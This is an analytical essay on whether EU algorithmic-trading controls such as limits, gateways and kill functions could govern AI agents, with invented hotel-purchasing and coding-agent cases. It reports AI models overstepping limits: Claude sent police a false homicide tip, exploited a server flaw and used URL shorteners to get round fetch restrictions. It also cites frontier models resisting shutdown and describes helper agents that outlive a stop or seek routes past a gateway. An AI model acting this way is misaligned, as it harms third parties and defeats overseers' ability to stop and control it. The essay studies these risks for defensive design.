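Knight's router averaged about 1,500 executions a second, so nobody could have approved them one by one. AI agents are much more varied, and one that books a single business trip a week leaves its user plenty of time to check the ticket. Danielsson wrote in December 2025 that even in finance, AI mostly assisted people who made the decisions, although the sector was moving towards having people supervise AI. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders, who have an obvious interest in the answer, said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while.

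A busy agent may also take few actions that could do damage. Suppose a coding agent makes 5,000 tool calls a day (requests to use another program, for example to read a file or send a message) and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to approve each one. Approving them all would take about 42 hours, which is a day's work for more than five people. But if only 20 of the calls change anything outside the agent's own workspace, a reviewer can approve those in ten minutes. In that case, the premise holds for the agent's tool calls in general but not for the ones that could do damage.

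Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, give a reason to expect this to change. They argue that in highly competitive markets, firms that take people out of the loop gain an advantage, and that human experts cannot effectively oversee AI that works at machine speed. The argument is strong for trading or bidding on advertisements, where a one-second delay can lose the deal. It is weaker for an agent that drafts contracts, because a client will not usually go elsewhere over a ten-minute delay.

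Human approval protects less than it appears to. Citigroup's trader approved the $444 billion basket, and someone who has approved 20 sound actions a day for a year is unlikely to read the next one closely. ESMA applies the trading rules even to orders that a person approves one by one. If an agent works slowly, its deployer therefore has a good reason to keep human approval for important actions, but not to do without automatic limits.

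### What took the place of approval

EU trading law regulated firms that had already stopped approving every order; it did not abolish a duty to do so. It requires these firms to set limits, monitor trading and be able to stop it. They must also test algorithms before using them, introduce them cautiously, label every order and assess themselves once a year. A lawmaker who copied only the kill function would leave out most of these requirements.

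The trading model also does not match the AI Act, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a high-risk system and override its individual outputs as well as interrupt it. Trading firms can manage without reviewing most individual orders because losses and gains are both sums of money, so gains on some orders can offset losses on others. If 100 faulty orders get through a firm's limits and cost it €500 each while its other orders earn €1 million, the firm is still €950,000 ahead and can carry on.

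Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses 100 mortgages and decides 10,000 other applications correctly. The correct decisions do not help the 100 people who were entitled to a loan. Each of them needs someone at the bank who can understand the refusal and reverse it. A numerical limit can reduce the number of wrong refusals, for instance by pausing the system after an unusual run of them, but it cannot correct any.

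Defenders of the trading model can reply that many agents make no decisions about people. The owner of an agent that reorders office supplies is in much the same position as a trading firm, since the agent's mistakes cost the owner money and the owner can set a budget for them. Limits, monitoring and a way to stop the agent may be nearly enough in that case. If a system screens job applicants, these controls can only supplement what Article 14 already requires, which is that the people overseeing the system can understand it and override its output.

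### Have the trading rules worked?

The EU rules have applied since January 2018, but the evidence about them is thin, and most of it concerns whether firms have the required controls. ESMA's review found that practices often diverged and were not always robust, while the FCA judged the pre-trade controls of all ten firms in its 2025 review adequate. Regulators can establish from such reviews that a firm has a price collar, but not how much damage the collar has prevented.

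Enforcement cases are not much more informative. The fines over Citigroup's 2022 basket show that supervisors punish weak controls, and that a large bank could have both hard and soft blocks and still lose $48 million. But supervisors don't fine firms over mistaken orders that a limit stopped, so a list of enforcement cases would make even an excellent set of rules look bad.

An absence of disasters would also be weak evidence that the rules work. Suppose no firm in the EU has had a failure on Knight's scale since 2018. If such failures would happen at random once every ten years on average without the rules, the chance of seeing none in nearly nine years is about 41 percent even if the rules did nothing. That chance falls to roughly 5 percent, which would make luck an unlikely explanation, only if failures would happen about every three years.

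Firms probably hold better evidence, since ESMA expects them to record how often each limit trips. Supervisors could collect those records, separate real errors from legitimate orders, and publish how many of each the limits block. Researchers can also deliberately send faulty orders in a simulation. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which cites RTS 6, uses simulation code to evaluate compliance controls for autonomous trading agents. Such work can test whether a check catches a bad order, but not whether a tired trader will act on the alert.

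There is less evidence about AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that published academic designs for AI trading agents lack controls that are mandatory in algorithmic trading, and that nobody has mapped those controls onto the parts of an agent. It also notes that there is no shared way to classify agent failures by where in the agent the fault occurred. Without one, it would be hard to compare incident counts from two companies.

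The premise is therefore plausible but unproven. The main argument for it is based on how such limits work. A limit that blocks orders at $100 million would have stopped Knight's router within a minute at its average rate. This argument doesn't depend on the record since 2018.

### Traders that learn

The rules may fit self-learning algorithms badly, even if they work for conventional ones. In the doctoral law thesis *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) examined AI traders built with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Azzutti distinguished four ways an AI trader can be involved in market manipulation. It can be the victim of someone else's manipulation, cause manipulation as an unintended side effect, be misused by someone to manipulate the market, or learn to manipulate the market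 by itself.

The limits in RTS 6 offer little protection in the last case. Suppose a learning algorithm discovers that if it offers 2,000 shares for sale and withdraws the offer a moment later, the price dips and it can buy more cheaply. Its orders are normal in price and size, its position stays small, and it makes money, so it triggers no loss limit. RTS 6 also requires firms to run automated surveillance for market manipulation, but Azzutti found shortcomings in the supervision behind it, including reliance on trading venues' cooperation, poor data availability and a lack of cross-market supervision. Legal liability is also hard to establish, because concepts such as intent and foreseeability were made for people, and nobody told the algorithm to manipulate the market.

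Azzutti's remedies include a clearer definition of manipulation, stronger liability, surveillance technology shared across the EU, and a risk-based regime for trading AI inspired by the AI Act. The last proposal would base trading law on AI law, the reverse of using trading rules as a model for AI. Ghetti and colleagues point in a similar direction, arguing that MiFID II assumes human agency at the centre of decision-making and leaves software developers entirely outside its scope.

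This criticism does not undermine the limits on order size and value, which apply however the order was produced. Azzutti makes a strong case against relying on the trading rules to catch profitable misconduct, but a fairly weak one against using them to contain sudden losses. The distinction also matters outside finance. An AI sales agent that misleads customers may meet its targets and stay within its budget, giving its owner no reason to stop it.

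### A false tip that went unnoticed

Recent incidents show how an agent's harmful actions can escape the kind of monitoring that trading firms use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes actions its Claude models took on real websites and servers. In one case Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or submitted sensitive forms when it should not have.

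Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Claude sent a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

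Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its own logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, so no investigator acted on it, and Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police still criticised the company for the delay.

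Knight's staff saw unwanted positions building up soon after the market opened, because the router's mistakes appeared in Knight's own accounts. The false tip cost Anthropic no money and changed no figure that anyone was monitoring, so a system designed to raise alerts within five seconds, as RTS 6 requires, would have had nothing to measure. A stop button would not have helped either, because the action was complete as soon as Claude submitted the form.

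The delay was not unique. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) found three of them. The fourth happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August, because the search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and Claude itself reviewed these and found no further cases as serious. Such searches help establish what happened, but they are closer to an audit than to real-time monitoring.

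Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The report is therefore good evidence that an agent's action can go unnoticed for months, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The cases also came from tests and internal use, and a company may watch a commercial service more closely.

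Anthropic has since started running some of its detection before a model's actions take effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspect ones as they occur. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles a hard block combined with an execution throttle. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report, but this was a mild test because the cases were already known. Anthropic itself switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

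### Six conditions behind the trading rules

The trading rules depend on several features of markets that are easy to take for granted. Some AI agents share them:

| Condition | In trading | Agents that meet it | Agents that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard unit of action | The order | Agents that only pay, buy or bid | Coding and browsing agents with many kinds of tool |
| A gateway that every action must pass | The firm's pre-trade controls | Agents that can act only through systems their deployer controls | Agents with an open browser or unrestricted command line |
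| A period in which actions can be cancelled | Time spent waiting in the order book | Agents whose payments, messages or code changes wait before taking effect | Agents that submit forms or delete files at once |
| An identifier for the responsible party | Codes for the algorithm, trader, desk or client | Agents with their own login inside a company | Agents that use other people's websites anonymously |
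| Limits expressible as numbers | Price, value, volume and position | Payment, purchasing and bulk e-mail agents | Agents whose harm lies in what they write or decide |
| Indifference to being stopped | Conventional algorithms | Simple automated workflows | Possibly agents built on the most capable models |

Few agents meet all six. A payment agent inside one bank comes close, and an agent that roams the web comes nowhere near.

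### A unit to count and a gateway to pass

Every order has a price, a quantity and a direction, so a firm can add up orders from different algorithms and compare the total with a limit. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to an order is a tool call, which software can easily log. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends monitoring tool calls independently of the agent. But the number of calls is a poor measure of risk, because one call may delete a database while a hundred others only read files. The survey also warns that a single malicious instruction, hidden in something the agent reads, can lead to mass e-mails or the misuse of credentials.

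A deployer can improve on a single limit on all tool calls by setting a separate limit for each type, such as reading, paying, sending and deleting. This works for an agent with a dozen known tools, but it works badly for one that controls a browser, because the same mouse click can open a menu or send a false statement to the police.

The gateway differs from the other conditions because in trading the law had to create it, by banning "naked" access. An AI law could similarly require an agent's actions to go through a checkpoint that the deployer controls, which would remove the objection that no such checkpoint exists today.

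Companies have begun to sell such checkpoints. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and the product blocks the credentials the agent needs. The product is as selective as the kill function in Article 12 of RTS 6, and it also prevents new actions, which Article 12 does not expressly require. But blocking credentials stops an agent only at services that require them, and the Philadelphia police form was open to the public.

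An agent may also find a way around a restriction. In Anthropic's October report, Claude used URL shorteners, which give long web addresses a short alias, to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Orders from Knight's router bypassed some controls because of where the firm had put those controls, not because the router looked for another route.

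People can also be wrong about whether an agent can get past its gateway. In the security tests, Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the open internet. A law that requires a gateway would therefore also need to require testing, from the agent's side, whether anything can bypass it.

Outside a single company, there may be no single gateway where an AI agent can be stopped. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three others, describes possible stops at many levels, from chips and data centres to networks and software. Each level has its own owner, who may be neither the developer nor the user of the AI system. In trading, a firm and its venues can divide the job of stopping, and the rules require them to be able to reach each other. An organisation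 affected by an unknown party's agent may first have to find out whom to contact.

### Time to cancel and someone to call

The kill function cancels orders that have not yet been executed, but many AI agents have no pending actions to cancel. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a Chinese commentary on American proposals, notes that shutting down a model does not recall instructions it has already sent to other systems. A stop has to extend to those systems as well.

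Where an agent's actions would take effect immediately, law or design can add a delay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting action in a market, to give others time to respond. Suppose an agent writes 60 e-mails a minute and a server holds each one for ten minutes before sending it. If staff stop the agent and the server 15 minutes after a fault begins, they can cancel 600 e-mails, but 300 have already been sent. The number sent is the rate multiplied by the difference between the response time and the delay, or 60 × (15 − 10). If staff respond within ten minutes, they can cancel every e-mail written since the fault began.

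Such a delay would give operators more time to stop an action than trading firms have, since an order can execute the moment it arrives. But it would also hold up every legitimate action, which is trivial for a newsletter and unacceptable for an agent that reroutes ambulances. A delay also helps only if somebody notices the fault before the delay ends. The false tip went undetected for 72 days, which is longer than any tolerable delay.

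An agent easily meets the identifier condition if it has its own account inside a company or pays from a known bank account. Meeting it is harder when the agent acts on strangers' systems. Anthropic approached the Philadelphia police, who had not traced the tip to the company. Public websites lack the membership system that lets a trading venue identify the firm behind every order. Firms must become members of the venue before they can trade, and each member answers for its clients.

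*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that when agents from several organisations share an environment, some of the arrangements for attributing and authorising their actions must cover all of those organisations. This is feasible in a closed marketplace whose operator can refuse unregistered agents. On the open web, it would require a common identification scheme and some reason for careless or dishonest operators to use it.

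### Limits without numbers

A price collar compares two numbers, so the same inputs always give the same result. Similar limits can apply to payments, purchases, bulk e-mails and record deletions. Huxiu recommends them for agents, for example as a cap on each payment, because the control can then check whether an action is within bounds without having to judge whether the AI is out of control.

Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic's written instructions in the Philadelphia case barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but left it free to send forms. A limit of zero forms would have prevented the tip if a control outside the model had enforced it, but a limit of ten would have let it through. When a single action can be seriously wrong because of its content, a limit on the number of actions works only if it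 is zero, and that would also block the harmless forms that make a browsing agent useful.

Judging the content of an agent's actions requires something like a classifier or a person. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a classifier catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 percent of the harmless actions. It raises about 109 alarms, of which about eleven in twelve are false. If every alarm blocks an action, the deployer loses about 100 harmless actions to stop nine harmful ones. If every alarm goes to a person, that person soon learns that alarms are usually wrong. Trading limits also cause false stops, but a firm can see exactly which number to change.

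*Type-Checked Compliance* avoids this uncertainty by using mathematical proof. This is possible because an order's size and a capital threshold are exact, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of a destructive form.

### Indifference to being stopped

A conventional trading algorithm behaves the same way whether or not someone is about to switch it off. The trading rules are based on this assumption, so the tests in RTS 6 cover whether a stop works under heavy load but not whether the algorithm will resist it. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, a Berkeley study found that seven frontier models worked to avoid being shut down.

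The trading model needs an addition for AI agents that might interfere with being stopped. The stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation, and the agent should have no access to the credentials, logs or settings that control it. RTS 6 already applies part of this idea to people. Traders may not change their own hard limits, and independent staff must monitor them, because traders have interests of their own. A law for advanced agents would have to protect the controls from the agent as well as from the people who use it.

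### Other models, and who decides

Even if all four premises were true, another model might suit AI agents better. Feldgoise and colleagues take theirs from industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect hazardous conditions. This is the closer comparison for an agent that controls machinery, because engineers can measure temperature and pressure and design a safe state in advance. The trading rules are more useful for agents that send large numbers of similar instructions to other parties, but neither model helps much with an agent that deceives someone in a single message.

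A stop duty must also specify who may order the stop. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that American proposals leave dangerously unclear who would pull an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Trading law has workable answers for its own field. The firm decides under a policy it has written in advance, and the venue can step in if the firm cannot act or the regulator has suspended it.

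The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security power over the most capable systems. According to Huxiu, the triggers include at least ten deaths, losses above $100 million, or an AI's attempt to conceal itself from shutdown. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have taken about ten minutes to lose $100 million. Huxiu objects that a switch triggered only after such losses can only respond to a disaster, while one triggered by every anomaly could cut off essential services by mistake. A government power of last resort may still be worth having for a system that its owner cannot or will not stop, but a limit on the size of a single payment takes effect before any money is lost.

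## Trading-style limits and stops applied to two AI agents

How much of EU trading law could work for an AI agent depends on what the agent does. The two cases below are invented. In the first, a fleet of purchasing agents orders supplies for a hotel chain and meets most of the six conditions the trading rules rely on. In the second, a coding agent with access to cloud servers starts other agents and meets few of those conditions.

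### Fifty agents that buy hotel supplies

A chain of 50 hotels gives each hotel a purchasing agent, which checks the stock and orders towels, food, cleaning products and software licences. Together the agents normally place about 20 orders an hour, at an average of €300 each. One night the stock database wrongly shows that every shelf is empty, and each agent starts placing two orders a minute. Together they now place 100 orders a minute and spend €30,000, or €500 a second.

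Every order must pass through a gateway, a separate program that the agents cannot change. The gateway caps the fleet's spending at €20,000 in any hour. If the agents have bought nothing in the past hour, they reach the cap after 40 seconds. The gateway passes 66 orders, worth €19,800, then rejects the 67th and disables the fleet. If the agents had already spent their usual €6,000 that hour, this would take 28 seconds. Without a cap, a manager who notices after ten minutes, like the unprepared staff in the earlier delay budget, would find 1,000 orders worth €300,000.

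The cap has to cover the whole fleet. If each agent had its own €20,000 cap and spent €10 a second, each would take more than 33 minutes to reach its cap, and by then the fleet would have spent €1 million. The gateway also has to count each order towards the cap as soon as it approves the order. If it waited 30 seconds for the supplier's confirmation, the agents could order another €15,000 of goods after reaching the cap. Trading firms should count open orders towards their limits for the same reason.

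The cap is easy to set because the fault makes the fleet spend 300 times faster than normal. A company whose agents normally buy €500 of goods a second would hit the same cap 40 seconds into every hour. That company would have to compare orders with demand instead, for example by refusing to buy more towels in a week than the hotel has guests. This resembles ESMA's check that child orders do not add up to more than the parent order.

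Some brokers already offer simple controls of this kind. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that the American broker Robinhood introduced accounts for AI agents in July 2026. Customers can limit the money and assets an agent can use and disconnect it instantly. They can also choose to approve every card purchase, which is practical for one person's shopping but would not work at 100 orders a minute. Breeden told central bankers that it is probably unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

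### Which purchases the company can take back

Suppose the manager who notices after ten minutes finds the 1,000 orders in these states:

| State of the order | Orders | Value | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, but not yet accepted by the supplier | 250 | €75,000 | Withdraw it before the supplier accepts |
| Accepted, with free cancellation until dispatch | 450 | €135,000 | Cancel it with the supplier |
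| Accepted, with no right to cancel | 200 | €60,000 | Negotiate, perhaps for a fee |
| Delivered at once, such as a software licence | 100 | €30,000 | None, unless the supplier offers a refund |

A supplier's acceptance is roughly equivalent to an execution in trading, since it usually creates a contract. If the manager acts quickly, the company can cancel up to €210,000 of its purchases but has to negotiate over the other €90,000. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases does not help, because it protects only consumers.

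The manager has to disable the agents before cancelling any orders. Otherwise the agents will detect that the goods are no longer coming and reorder them, just as the router in the earlier example refilled the order book.

The company could avoid most of this trouble with a delay like the one on e-mails in the earlier example. If the gateway held each order for 15 minutes before sending it, all 1,000 orders would still be at the gateway after ten minutes, and the manager could delete them with one command. A hotel loses nothing by ordering towels 15 minutes later. The company would still want the cap, in case nobody notices the fault before the first orders go out.

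### The trading rules as controls on the fleet

| Part of the trading model | Control on the purchasing agents |
|---|---|
| Identifier on every action | Each order names the agent, the hotel, the responsible manager and the stock data behind it |
| Gateway outside the agent's control | Only the gateway has the payment details and the suppliers' log-ins |
| Hard limits | €2,000 per order, €20,000 per hour for the fleet, and approved suppliers only |
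| Throttle that a named person resets | The fleet stays off until the head of purchasing turns it back on |
| Revocation of credentials | The gateway refuses the agents' log-ins |
| Cancellation of pending actions | Staff delete the held orders, then cancel the sent ones, starting with the most valuable |
| Written usage policy | The night manager may stop the fleet alone, and hotels order fresh food by telephone until it restarts |
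| Drill | Staff feed false stock figures to a test copy at night and time the response |

The identifier includes the stock data because the agents' names would not help much here, since all 50 agents are misbehaving and none of them is the cause. If only three hotels had faulty figures, the manager could cancel only those hotels' orders.

The throttle's protection depends on the person who resets it. If the head of purchasing turns the fleet back on without finding the fault, and the gateway starts counting again from zero, the agents can spend another €20,000 in 40 seconds. Fifteen such periods would bring the total to €300,000, the same as with no cap. The company should restart the fleet with a much lower cap, as trading firms do with a new algorithm.

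Trading controls don't fully carry over to hotel purchasing. A trading firm can ask a venue to cancel all its orders there, but a hotel chain with 80 suppliers has to follow 80 cancellation procedures. The firm can also usually sell unwanted shares at some price, while a hotel with 40,000 surplus towels may have to store them.

Spending limits also miss small purchases that should not be made at all. Suppose a fraudster tricks one agent into paying €250 a day for goods that never arrive. The payments would stay far below both spending limits but cost the company €91,250 a year. The list of approved suppliers would stop them, as long as the agents cannot add to it.

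### A coding agent that starts other agents

An online shop asks a coding agent to change its database to store prices in cents instead of euros. The agent has access to the shop's cloud account, where it can rent servers and run programs on them. It starts three helper agents on separate servers, and each helper starts three more, making 13 agents in all. An engineer notices strange activity and ends the main agent's process, but the other 12 agents keep running.

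They keep running because each is a separate program on its own server, with its own instructions and login, and none depends on the main agent to continue. The main agent may not stay off for long either. Cloud platforms often restart a program that has stopped, since most such stops are accidental.

A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* describes several ways work can continue after a shutdown. A system may restart at another site, queued tasks may still run, and an agent may already have triggered actions in other systems. Cutting the helpers off from their AI model would therefore stop them from choosing a next step, but a script they had already launched would run to the end.

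Axios reported that real agents also escaped their intended controls and worked together in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI overhauled its response system afterward.

To find the 12 survivors, the engineer needs to know which agent started which. If every agent's log-in records its own identification code and that of the agent that started it, a single search will find all the main agent's descendants. RTS 6 similarly requires a firm whose clients pass on their market access to be able to tell the indirect users' orders apart. But the search will miss any helper that logged in with an employee's password it had found.

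### Stopping halfway through a change

Suppose the shop's database holds a million prices in euros, and one of the helpers launches a script that converts them to cents by multiplying each by 100. The script converts 2,500 prices a second, and the engineer stops it after four minutes. The database now contains 600,000 prices in cents and 400,000 in euros, with nothing to show which are which.

The script would have finished in another 2 minutes and 40 seconds if the engineer had left it alone. Because it was stopped, a €50 jacket may be stored as 5,000 or as 50. The shop's software will sell the unconverted jackets for 50 cents if it reads the figures as cents, or charge €5,000 for the converted ones if it reads them as euros. Running the script again from the beginning would multiply the first 600,000 prices by 100 a second time.

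Finishing is better only if the script is correct. If it contains the fault, the engineer has kept 400,000 prices from being corrupted by stopping it. A trading firm with a half-finished hedge has the same problem, and in both cases the person in charge may not know enough to choose well within a few minutes.

Database engineers have a partial remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. If the engineer interrupts a transaction, the database restores the old prices. But a transaction normally covers only one database. The agents may also have changed the shop's software, deleted old servers or e-mailed customers, and the database cannot undo those actions.

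Having the agents work on a copy of the shop is safer. Engineers test the copy and then switch customers over to it, so stopping the agents before the switch doesn't affect customers. The switch is also a good point for human approval, since it happens once and matters more than the thousands of steps before it.

Ending all 13 processes does not by itself put the shop in a safe state. A reasonable definition for this case would be:

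- No agent in the group can start another agent, program or server.
- None of their log-ins works, including any they created themselves.
- Their queued and scheduled tasks cannot start.
- The shop uses a complete set of prices, old or new, or is closed to customers.
- The logs and copies of the servers still exist, so that engineers can find out what happened.

The engineer should first block new requests at the gateway and close the shop before touching the database, and delete the agents' servers last, because they contain much of the evidence. ESMA's "single decision" standard would suit this case well, because the stop needs several switches but the engineer should not need anyone else's consent to use them.

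### Where the controls on the coding agent fall short

| Control | For the coding agent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Each agent's log-in records which agent started it | A helper may use an employee's log-in |
| Gateway | Only the gateway can give instructions to the cloud account | A rented server may have another route to the internet |
| Hard limits | 15 agents, 20 servers, and no deletion of backups | One permitted command can ruin a database |
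| Throttle | Five refused requests disable the whole group until the engineer on duty restarts it | Harmful requests that the gateway permits do not count |
| Revocation | The gateway and cloud account refuse every log-in in the group | Temporary log-ins may work until they expire |
| Cancellation | The engineer freezes queued and scheduled tasks | Interrupting a running task may be unsafe |
| Written policy | The shop decides in advance which changes to finish and which to reverse | The agents may make a change that nobody planned for |
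| Drill | Engineers stop the main agent in a test and look for survivors | They may not know everywhere to look |

A-Team Insight recommends many of the same measures, including revoking credentials, suspending access to other software, blocking tools and freezing task queues. These measures work best together. For example, if the helpers' log-ins last an hour and the engineer only stops them from renewing, a helper that has just renewed could keep working for nearly another hour unless the gateway also checks each request.

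The limit on the number of agents is the closest equivalent to a trading limit, because agents are easy to count. If the nine newest helpers each tried to start three more, the group would grow from 13 to 40. The limit of 15 would allow only two of those 27. The limit would not have prevented the damage to the prices, because one agent with one script was enough to cause it.

A coding agent might also look for a way past the gateway while trying to finish its task. The drill should therefore test whether the agents can reach the internet, or the gateway's settings, by any other route.

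### Agent identities and the Financial Stability Board

Firms that handle agents' trades or purchases also need identifiers for settling disputes. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects that the parties to a lawsuit would first have to prove what the user had authorised, which version of the agent acted and which controls applied. Aristidou predicts that the law may come to require verifiable agent credentials and logs that reveal tampering. Adoni calls the idea "Know Your Agent", after banks' "Know Your Customer" checks.

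A log that is adequate for a court case two years later may not help an engineer who has two minutes to stop an agent. The engineer needs to be able to search for the agent's identifier immediately, and the identifier has to be linked to a control that can block the agent. Verified credentials would let the hotel chain's suppliers refuse orders from agents that the chain has disowned. But credentials only prove whose agent it is, so they would not prevent a correctly identified agent from ordering 1,000 unwanted deliveries.

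Official guidance for finance is moving in a similar direction. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a consultation report with 12 "sound practices" for using AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) groups them into governance, the management of AI systems throughout their life (including human oversight), and cyber risk. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* also lists risks from outside suppliers, which matter in both invented cases if the companies rent their AI models.

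The FSB defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. Both the hotel's fleet and the coding agent would probably qualify, although they need very different stops. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's advice on oversight, which points banks towards using AI to monitor AI.

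Such a monitor would add little to the hotel chain's spending cap, which needs only arithmetic. It could be valuable for the coding agent, because someone or something has to judge whether a command is dangerous. But a monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, so the fixed limits and the gateway should work without it.

Unlike RTS 6, the FSB's practices are not binding on firms. In its consultation, the Financial Stability Board (2026) asked whether they were flexible enough for newer types of AI. Flexibility is sensible while agents change so quickly, but it also lets a firm adopt the human oversight practice without working out how long its staff need to stop an agent. Comments closed on 22 July, and the FSB planned a final report for October 2026.

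### The British proposal to shut down data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with help from the campaign group ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government its own emergency switch. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the amendment was aimed at AI that poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. More than ten MPs from several parties support it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

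*Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed that regulations could let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. A minister could therefore require an operator to stop one AI system without shutting down the whole data centre, much as Article 12 lets a trading firm cancel any or all of its orders.

The bill passed the Commons in June 2026 and went to the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). There the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot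 simply turn AI off".

In October the government tabled an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from happening again. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises what appears to be the same clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

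By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, so the proposed shutdown power was not in force. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). That article covers the bill's rules on reporting incidents and notifying customers but does not mention a shutdown power. The government opposes such a power, which makes it unlikely to pass, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

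### Why one large switch may miss its target

Suppose seven of the shop's 13 agents run in a British data centre and six run in other countries. If a minister shuts the British site, the other six keep running, and the cloud platform may restart the seven elsewhere, so that all 13 are running again. Companies pay for this kind of backup to keep services available when a building loses power, and it works the same way when a government causes the outage.

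Closing the data centre could harm its other users more than the agents. A-Team Insight notes that trading systems, market data and the systems that complete trades may depend on the same infrastructure. A trading firm with servers there could lose the ability to cancel its own orders and would then have to ask each trading venue to cancel them.

The UK has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, and a fault at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 took down services worldwide. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records a minister's point that some smaller data centres supply essential services. Switching off a small data centre is therefore not necessarily safe.

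The Cabinet Office made a different argument, that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent its development or misuse elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on a British switch for protection against foreign AI, but it is a weaker objection to a power to shut down systems that run in Britain. A-Team Insight accepts that a shutdown order could work against a system concentrated in the UK, for example by stopping the training of a new model.

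Most of these objections apply to closing a whole data centre, and Sobel's amendment would also have allowed a narrower order. But a data-centre operator can stop one AI system only if someone knows which machines it runs on and what else depends on them. A-Team Insight warns that without this information, authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services. Operators often rent out machines without knowing what their customers run on them. A law that relied on narrow shutdown orders would therefore have to require cloud companies and their customers to record this information before an emergency, as RTS 6 requires firms to know which algorithm is behind every trading order.
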